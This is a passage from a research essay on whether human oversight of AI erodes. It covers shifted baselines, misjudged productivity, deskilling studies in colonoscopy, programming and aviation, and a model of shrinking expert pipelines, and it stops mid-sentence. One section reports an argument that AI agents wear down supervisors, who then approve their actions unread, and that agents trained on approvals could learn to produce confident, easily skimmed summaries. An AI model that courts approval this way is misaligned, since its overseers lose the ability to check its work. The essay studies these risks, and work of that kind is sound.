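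Newcomers then inherit the lowered standard. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* compares Challenger with Columbia, the shuttle NASA lost in 2003 after years of accepting damage from falling foam. New staff may not question an established practice, or may object at first and give way once they learn how things are done. Only 40% of staff responded to the survey NASA commissioned after Columbia, and Vaughan doubted it because insiders can be blind to parts of their own culture.

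Hindsight makes this account look more predictive than it is. Every shuttle mission had anomalies, most of which never caused a disaster, and NASA did stop flights for dangers it recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct. A tolerated anomaly is therefore weak evidence of drift. A better test is whether anyone still compares current performance with the original standard.

The same drift could easily happen in the oversight of AI. Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft 1,000 claim decisions a month, and 2% of them are wrong. At first, its staff read every draft and catch all 20 errors. After six months without a complaint, they read one draft in five, and later one in twenty. They now find about one error a month. A manager who tracks the number of errors found would see a 95% improvement, though the AI still gets 2% of its decisions wrong.

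### Misjudging one's own work with AI

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, so managers who ask reviewers whether they still check AI well may not get accurate answers.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

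METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the experiment, thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, so the slowdown result is out of date. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant here, because they were experts working on familiar projects and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR also had trouble repeating the experiment, partly because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. But between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. As people become unwilling to work without AI, researchers lose the comparison they need to measure its effects.

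*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error in three studies of 2,691 people doing simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or summarising a short text. On average, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. They predicted quite accurately how long they would take on their own, so the error was almost entirely in estimating how long they would take with AI. People also used AI on 47% of tasks, while others had predicted they would use it on 33%.

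Yu and colleagues told some people to use AI on two tasks and had others start without it. The first group then chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for the second, and estimated less accurately how much time it saved. The study was a single session with tasks of under five minutes, so it provides little evidence about years of professional work.

People also overrate their work with AI. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024, journal version 2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their own scores. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us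 overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers offered extra money for accurate self-assessment, and most participants rarely sent the AI more than one prompt per question.

None of these experiments measured how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that two people can produce identical work with AI and still differ widely in their ability to find errors in it. A reviewer can therefore learn little about her own skill from good results. The closest evidence is earlier research, cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse in a later exam without it and didn't recognise that they had.

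People may still notice part of the problem. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports on people's problem-solving at three points in time. As they used AI more, they became less confident that they could verify its answers, even though they increasingly overrated the results. Asking reviewers whether checking has become harder may therefore be worthwhile, as long as nobody treats their answers as a measure of skill.

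### A baseline test for oversight

No published study appears to have tested whether people who oversee AI have a shifted baseline. A radiology department could test this if it had introduced an AI tool for detecting bleeds on head scans in, say, 2020.

The department would first need to know whether performance had changed. It could take archived scans from 2018, when radiologists worked without the tool, and use the patients' later diagnoses to establish which scans showed a bleed. The original reports would show how many of those bleeds the radiologists caught. Today's radiologists would then read scans from the same archive with the tool switched off. The set should include plenty of normal scans, because otherwise a radiologist could score well by reporting a bleed on every scan. If possible, the department should mix the old scans into routine work, since people concentrate harder when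 they know they're being tested.

A large decline would be fairly easy to detect. Under the usual statistical conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the department needs about 140 readings of scans with bleeds from each period to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 78%. It needs nearly 1,800 from each period to distinguish 90% from 87%. A single department would probably miss the start of a decline unless it pooled its results with others.

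Before anyone sees these results, the researchers would ask each radiologist how many of 100 bleeds a typical colleague would have caught without software in 2018, how many one would catch today, and how many a competent radiologist should catch. The third answer is the radiologist's own standard, which is what Pauly feared would slip.

They should put these questions to radiologists who worked for several years before the tool arrived and to those who trained with it from the start. They should also include retired radiologists, in case those who stayed are unusual, and radiologists of all ages at a hospital that never bought the tool. If younger and older radiologists differ just as much there, the tool is probably not the cause of the difference. Asking the same people again every two years would provide the evidence over time that the ecological studies lack.

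These invented results show why the records are necessary:

| Bleeds caught per 100 without the tool, in 2018 and today | Veterans' estimate for 2018 | Newcomers' estimate for 2018 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, then 78 | 90 | 78 | Generational amnesia |
| 90, then 78 | 78 | 78 | Veterans have forgotten and newcomers never knew |
| 90, then 78 | 90 | 90 | Everyone knows about the decline |
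| 78, then 78 | 90 | 78 | Veterans remember a better past that never existed |

The answers in the top and bottom rows are identical, but only the top row describes a shifted baseline. In the second row, veterans and newcomers agree, so a survey that only compared the two groups would miss the problem.

It would count against a shifted baseline if performance had not fallen, if newcomers estimated the 2018 figure as accurately as veterans do, or if newcomers set an equal or higher standard for a competent radiologist. Newcomers who know the old figure and still accept a lower one may have decided that unaided reading matters less now that the tool catches most bleeds. That could be a mistake, but it doesn't come from ignorance of the past, so reminding them of the past won't change their minds.

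Many workplaces never recorded how well their staff did before AI. They could compare themselves with similar workplaces that haven't adopted it, much as ecologists compare shrunken grasslands with stable ones, though those workplaces may differ in other ways. Old case files and retired staff's recollections are weaker evidence, but Pauly would have used them. These workplaces can also test their staff without AI this year and record what those staff consider good work, to give their successors a baseline.

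## Does working with AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But people judge their own work with AI poorly, so it is better to test their skills without it. Researchers have now done this with doctors, programmers, students and call-centre staff.

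The results depend partly on whether the person ever had the skill. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, usually through lack of practice, as when a translator's German grammar fades after years of correcting machine output. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training, as may happen to a student who uses translation software for every assignment. Testing the translator every year would reveal her decline. The student has no earlier score for comparison, so the problem can be detected only by comparing him with people who trained without the software. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds a third risk, mis-skilling, in which people learn mistakes from the AI. This can happen at any point in a career.

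### Experienced doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Colonoscopy is a convenient place to look for deskilling because AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen and a clinic can switch it off.

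Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that the same 19 endoscopists performed without it in the three months afterwards. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

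A random schedule decided which days had AI, but the main comparison is between the periods before and after AI was introduced, and other things changed too. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier and more tired.

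A heavier workload may have made the doctors rush, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so it left out the screening procedures that stopped in January. Diagnostic work may have replaced screening, and the doctors' overall workload could have risen much less than 74%. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

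The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, barely changed the result. When the researchers grouped patients by reason for examination, detection fell in all five groups, though no single drop was statistically significant. Neither check is precise, because the reason was unknown for 35% of patients before the software arrived and 40% afterwards.

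Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures with AI, compared with 28.4% a few months earlier, when they had no such software. Yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill, or become so inattentive, that the software couldn't make up for it. Or perhaps something else, such as a different mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without AI. A centre that went through the same suspension without buying the software could have helped to separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

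Most of the drop came from the two centres that had started with the highest rates, 39.7% and 29.4%. Unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average on their own, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer risk, and the number found per procedure stayed the same.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots growths, doctors may get less practice at spotting them and give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

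### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The team counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, instead of counting adenomas.

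| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also hadn't improved their results while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and had no reason to lose skill. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden any harm.

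The two teams also tested their doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors may have developed a habit of waiting for the software to point things out, rather than lost the ability to recognize adenomas.

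Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after their clinic introduced AI and also found no decline in how well they performed without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. A commentary on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, though here too the doctors had plenty of time to improve through ordinary learning.

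The evidence that AI causes deskilling in medicine is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one.

### People who are still learning

Never-skilling is easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in an experiment published in 2025. Some students practised as usual, some used an open chatbot that would supply answers, and some used a guided tutor that made them work through the problem. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than with ordinary practice, and 127% higher with the tutor, according to *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026).

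Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor group did about as well as those who had never had AI, so the guided design avoided the harm but showed no gain in learning. The experiment covered particular maths topics and used a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old, so the 17% is not a general estimate. The more durable lesson is that practice scores were a poor guide to what students could do alone.

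*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar test of working programmers, run for the AI company Anthropic. The 52 participants used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

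Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, and some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions that asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Their explanation is plausible, but they hadn't planned the breakdown by question type, and with 26 people in each group the pattern could easily be due to chance.

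The trial has other limits. It lasted about an hour, the quiz came straight afterwards, and nobody needed Trio for their job. It also measured how much people learned about something new and did not measure whether they forgot what they already knew. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with AI agents, which need less human participation than a chat assistant.

Their pilot studies showed that unassisted performance can be hard to measure in practice. In the first, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings only reduced this to 25%, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked for AI use with screen recordings.

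### Losing a skill or not bothering to use it

Ten minutes with AI can be enough to lower people's scores when they then work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of them and the control group 77%. In a reading test with the same design, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

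An earlier experiment with fractions showed a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its method was flawed. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by asking the AI.

People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the gap between the groups needs another explanation. Part of it is probably a missing warm-up, because the control group had just practised on 11 similar problems and many people in the AI group had not. Another part seems to be lower effort. In two of the three experiments, the AI group was significantly more likely to skip test problems, even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Pay didn't depend on the score either, so a professional treating a patient might try harder.

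These results make the Polish ones easier to believe, because they show that performance without AI can drop quickly, long before any skill has had time to decay. They also make the Polish results less alarming, because that drop may come from reduced effort rather than lost skill. A reviewer who has stopped trying misses as many errors as one who no longer knows how to find them, but the first might only need a different routine, while the second needs retraining.

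### When AI leaves people more capable

Customer support agents seem to have learned from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 agents at one company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. Tsipursky reports that when the assistant went down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best agents.

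The company didn't schedule the outages as an experiment, so they provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. But the evidence comes from real work over a longer period than a one-hour quiz, and it contradicts the idea that relying on AI always makes people worse at working without it.

AI can also write good teaching material. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Those given maths help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. Gains from help written by human tutors were slightly smaller than those from ChatGPT's help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

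Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 tested what happens when people suddenly lose access. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. The novices had evidently been using it badly, but they hadn't become helpless without it. ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, so their skills had had little time to weaken.

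Tsipursky offers a plausible hypothesis that the results conflict because people have to do different things with the AI's help. A support agent reads a suggestion, adapts it, and sees how the customer responds, while a student who copies a solution does none of this. Some of the experiments fit this hypothesis. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of programmers using the assistant. Those who asked it only to explain concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while those who had it write all the code averaged 39%. In the larger fractions experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints.

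But these people chose how to use AI, and the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The groups in the programming trial also had only two to seven people each. Bastani's experiment is better evidence that design matters, because students were randomly assigned to the chatbot or the tutor.

### What pilots forget

Airlines automated much of their pilots' work decades ago, so aviation can show which parts of a skill last. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand quite well, even those who said they rarely practised.

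The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand. Without the map display, some struggled to keep track of where the plane was or to decide on the next navigational step. Some also failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, the abilities that fade first are the ones a supervisor needs most. A test of how well a pilot lands the plane won't show whether that pilot would notice a faulty instrument. An organisation that wants to detect deskilling should therefore test judgement separately from routine execution.

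Casner's team tested each pilot at one point in time, though, so they couldn't measure how fast either ability had declined or be sure that the weaker one had ever been strong. Hand-flying skills can weaken too. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann compared 126 pilots and found that those on long-haul routes, who make far fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than those on short-haul routes.

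### Doing a task and catching errors in it

Almost all of these studies measure how well people do a task themselves. Oversight requires the slightly different skill of noticing errors in an AI system's work. The two skills overlap, but a score for one can be a misleading measure of the other.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have one polyp, and software finds 900 of them. Two doctors working without the software would each find 800, so they would score the same on a test of unassisted performance. But the first doctor would find only 20 of the 100 polyps the software misses, while the second would find 80, which makes the second a better overseer. If both doctors accept all of the software's correct marks, the first doctor and the software together find 920 polyps, while the second doctor and the software find 980.

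Even this assumes that doctors search as carefully with the software on as with it off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter published with that of van de Sande and colleagues, two other endoscopists add that AI led doctors to mistake more normal tissue for polyps. So a doctor who is excellent at detection without AI might still be poor at checking the software.

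It is unclear whether using AI weakens people's ability to check work more than their ability to do it. Someone who reviews AI output all day gets a lot of practice at reviewing, and recognising a mistake is often easier than producing the right answer. But practice helps mainly when people find out how they did, and a reviewer who misses an error usually never hears about it, so she might review for years and get faster without getting better at finding errors.

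We have very little evidence to settle this. Of the studies above that tested people after they had worked with AI, only Shen and Tamkin's included finding faults in finished work, in the debugging part of the quiz. The researchers, not an AI system, wrote those faults. The colonoscopy studies counted growths that doctors found for themselves, the school experiment graded students' own answers, and the call-centre study measured how many issues agents resolved.

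In an experiment with 758 management consultants, researchers chose a business problem on which AI tends to go wrong. Consultants who used AI were about a fifth less likely to solve it than those who didn't, and many of them evidently failed to catch the AI's mistake. But the experiment measured how people perform while AI is misleading them, not whether using AI had weakened their skills. They might have performed just as badly on their first day with it. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned professionals to work with or without AI for several months and then compared how many of an AI system's errors each group could catch.

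### Do AI agents weaken their own supervisors?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is worse with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Somebody has to supervise an agent as it works, because by the time it gives its final answer it may already have deleted a file or sent private data to the wrong person. But the agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People get tired of this and start approving without looking.

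Mitchell and colleagues also claim that long use of AI erodes the abilities that supervision depends on, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe a possible feedback loop as well. If developers train agents to treat approvals as success, careless approvals will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will make later supervisors even less careful.

There is fairly good evidence that people often check AI work poorly. In research on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents, for example, the programmers tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. But this doesn't show that they used to check better, since someone who approves too much at the end of a long day may check well the next morning.

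The claim about lasting damage has weaker support. The paper is a review with no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence concerns people who used AI to do their own tasks, rather than people who supervised agents. It also relies on personal accounts and on a study that found less brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with AI. Liu and colleagues list that study among those with small samples, and a brain that is less active during an easier task hasn't necessarily lost any ability. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and don't identify an agent that developed this way.

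They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but how well people will adapt is still a guess, and agents capable of a full day's work are too new for anyone to have studied the effects of spending years supervising them.

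The slogan seems too strong, because supervising automation didn't harm all of Casner's pilots equally. Those who kept their minds on the flight did better at the thinking tasks, so the damage may come from passive supervision. This would support several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, such as having people regularly do the work without AI, or record their own judgement before they see the agent's. These remedies take time, and the paper cites early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

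A company could test whether regular days without AI agents are worthwhile by randomly choosing half of its reviewers to work without agents one day a week for six months. It could then give both halves the same sample of agents' work and count the mistakes each half catches.

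## Will there be enough experts to check AI in twenty years?

Regular days without AI may keep today's reviewers in practice, but those reviewers will retire, and most of their replacements will have to start as juniors.

### A profession of 100 reviewers

Suppose a country has 100 specialists who review the output of AI systems. Each works for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, so about 3.3 retire each year and the same number of juniors replace them. Then AI takes over the routine work juniors used to do, and employers hire only one junior a year.

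The profession now shrinks by 2.3 people a year until it reaches 30, the number that one entrant a year can sustain. An ecologist would call the loss of the other 70 an extinction debt, because its cause is already in place but the loss has yet to happen.

| Years after hiring falls | All reviewers | Reviewers with at least ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67 |
| 5 | 88 | 67 |
| 10 | 77 | 67 |
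| 15 | 65 | 55 |
| 20 | 53 | 43 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 |

Most employers would watch the number of experienced reviewers. That number doesn't change for ten years after the cut, because everyone who reaches ten years' experience in that time joined before it. Average experience rises from 15 years to 18 over the first decade, so the profession looks better qualified while it has fewer and fewer people to replace its experienced reviewers.

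The replacement ratio gives a much earlier warning. It is the number of entrants divided by the number needed to keep a profession the same size, and here it drops from 1 to 0.3 in the first year. It also predicts the profession's eventual size, since a profession of 100 with a ratio of 0.3 is shrinking toward 30.

These figures assume that hiring falls suddenly and stays low, nobody joins in mid-career, and everyone stays for exactly 30 years. If instead 3.3% of people leave each year regardless of age, about 55 remain after 30 years. The experienced group still doesn't shrink in the first decade unless its members start leaving faster than before.

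Shorter careers speed up the decline. If reviewers work for only 20 years, a profession of 100 needs five entrants a year to maintain its size. If it hires only one a year, the ratio of hires to needed entrants is 0.2, and the number of reviewers falls to 80 after five years and 20 after twenty.

Employers can reverse the decline by hiring again, but the number of experienced people recovers slowly. If employers return to hiring 3.3 juniors a year ten years after the cut, the total stops falling at once, at 77, but the experienced group is only starting to shrink. It drops from 67 to 43 over the next ten years, stays there for another ten, and returns to 67 only 40 years after the cut. Employers who wait for a shortage of experienced people before hiring again will therefore lose about another third of them.

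They could catch up sooner by hiring more than 3.3 juniors a year. To close the gap in five years, they would need to hire eight a year, and experienced people would have to teach them all. There are 67 possible teachers in year ten, but only 43 in year twenty if hiring stays low. If a lack of teachers starts to limit hiring, each generation could be smaller than the last, and the profession would shrink towards zero rather than 30.

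AI might help by training juniors faster. If it cut the time needed to become an expert from ten years to five, the profession would eventually have 25 experts rather than 20 with one entrant a year, still far below the original 67. Faster training would make it easier to catch up, but it can't compensate for hiring so few people.

The country might also need fewer experts. If AI lets one reviewer do the work of three, about 33 may be enough, and hiring one junior a year is nearly enough to maintain that number. But AI also produces more work to check, and a hospital needs enough people to take over when its software fails, even if fewer could handle a normal day. The replacement ratio shows whether a profession is growing or shrinking, but someone still has to decide whether it will have too few experts.

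### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on entry-level hiring comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

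Employers have reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs mainly by hiring fewer of them, since those already in these jobs have become less likely to leave. In a footnote, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms have cut this hiring below the rate that would replenish the group, but haven't done so for other workers. The decline occurs mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people use it more as an aid.

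This barely shows in overall employment figures. Fortune (2026) reports that the most exposed occupations shrank by 0.2% in the year to April 2026, while the least exposed grew by 0.1%.

The fall in hiring is much smaller than in the example of the 100 reviewers. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in June 2026 turned 22 after ChatGPT came out. If the exposed occupations were in balance in 2022 and people always join them in their early twenties, an 11% drop suggests an average replacement ratio of about 0.9 since then. At that rate, 100 reviewers would become 98 after five years and 90 after thirty.

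The current ratio may be lower, because the gap is still widening. Some occupations are also worse off than others. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites an earlier version of the payroll study, in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025. These data offer no guide to professions such as radiology, because future radiologists are usually still in medical school at 25.

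### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their figures don't show AI caused the decline. Interest rates are one alternative explanation, because they started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, which stays at about 18 percentage points. However, the adjustment relies on how jobs responded to rate changes before 2020, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

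Another explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting this. By mid-2020, exposed jobs for young people had gained 13 points on less exposed jobs compared with 2018–2019. They have since lost 30 points. The first 13 returned them to their old relative level by November 2022, so over-hiring doesn't easily explain the other 17. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference to the decline.

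Adjusting for education weakens the result more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant. It isn't clear that they should adjust for education, because if AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

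Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large census survey, where the true figure could be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs gaining ground, although changes in the survey's weighting may account for some of this. Hospitals and government offices have many AI systems that need checking, and the evidence that fewer young people are being hired is weakest there.

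Some of the 19% shortfall almost certainly has causes other than AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, reports that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of adjustments, and that non-AI factors probably drove the earlier part.

Researchers disagree about how much AI has reduced junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between the two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link with AI remained. Humlum and Vestergaard called their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. According to Catrinescu, the European Central Bank mainly blames a cooling economy for young people's difficulties in the euro area, and the OECD finds that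 the role of language models "appears to be limited".

The cause of the slump in junior hiring matters for the future supply of experts because it affects whether hiring will recover. A slump caused by interest rates should end when the economy improves, but employers have less reason to hire juniors again if AI can do their work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports a 2026 survey in which 31.3% of firms that answered expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring and 5.5% expected AI to increase it. The most common answer was that it would have no effect. Among large firms in the information economy, 43% expected a reduction. The survey didn't measure how large the changes would be, and plans can change quickly. Catrinescu notes that American employers expected in autumn to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring planned to hire 5.6% more.

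### Relying on expertise built before AI

The Brookings commentary on borrowed expertise describes today's productivity gains as partly a transfer from the future, because firms save money now by skipping the years of unaided practice that future experts need. The missing practice doesn't show in junior employees' work, since a memo written with AI may look the same as one written without it.

A firm can stop hiring juniors and recruit experienced people from its competitors later, but if every firm does this, there will be nobody to recruit. The commentary cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of 65 million workers at 280,000 firms, which found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior hiring sharply compared with other firms, while their senior employment hardly changed.

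The commentary goes too far when it describes the expert population as "drawn down without replacement", because employers in exposed occupations are still hiring young people, though fewer of them. The commentary also predicts that the next generation will have poorer judgement, but its evidence comes mostly from short experiments and the author's own students.

It cites those students in reply to the objection that AI could be an excellent tutor. The author, a university professor, agrees that it could, but sees students asking for answers rather than hints. That habit is common, but a guided tutor avoided the harm to learning in the school maths experiment. Schools and employers therefore have some control over the outcome.

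Juniors might also learn by checking AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines such a career for call centres, in which people move from handling calls to dealing with difficult cases, then to evaluating quality, designing AI conversations and supervising operations. It leaves open whether firms will pay for this or just hire fewer juniors. *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of software engineers, found that some juniors try to build judgement by limiting their use of AI. The seniors drew on experience they gained before they had AI, which their successors won't have.

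Hiring could recover without producing many new experts. In Catrinescu's model of a firm, junior jobs typically reach a low point in 2027. Juniors then make up a growing share of the staff, because AI lets them do work that used to need a senior. But in the model they become seniors only by practising tasks that AI can't do, and there are fewer and fewer of these tasks. The firm stops producing seniors unless it deliberately gives juniors this work and makes them answerable for it.

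In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it first has fewer seniors than it needs. The loss is 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates are speculative because they depend on how quickly AI absorbs experts' unwritten knowledge, and Catrinescu has no measurement of that. The model does show that the replacement ratio can look misleadingly healthy if it counts everyone who is hired rather than those likely to become competent reviewers.

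Who teaches the juniors also matters. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices learn unwritten skills from the expert they work for. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices work for weaker experts instead. The next generation then learns less, even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. If automation saves the best experts enough time to take on more novices, the next generation learns more. Ide thinks early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but direct evidence on where displaced juniors go is scarce.

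### Can good advice erode shared knowledge?

A profession could also lose knowledge without losing members if they stop studying difficult cases. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen.

A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the patient. When she works hard on a difficult case, she learns about the patient, which is her main reward. She also learns a little about the disease, which helps other doctors once it becomes part of shared medical knowledge. If AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she makes a better decision today with less effort, but she contributes less to what other doctors know.

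In the model, shared knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

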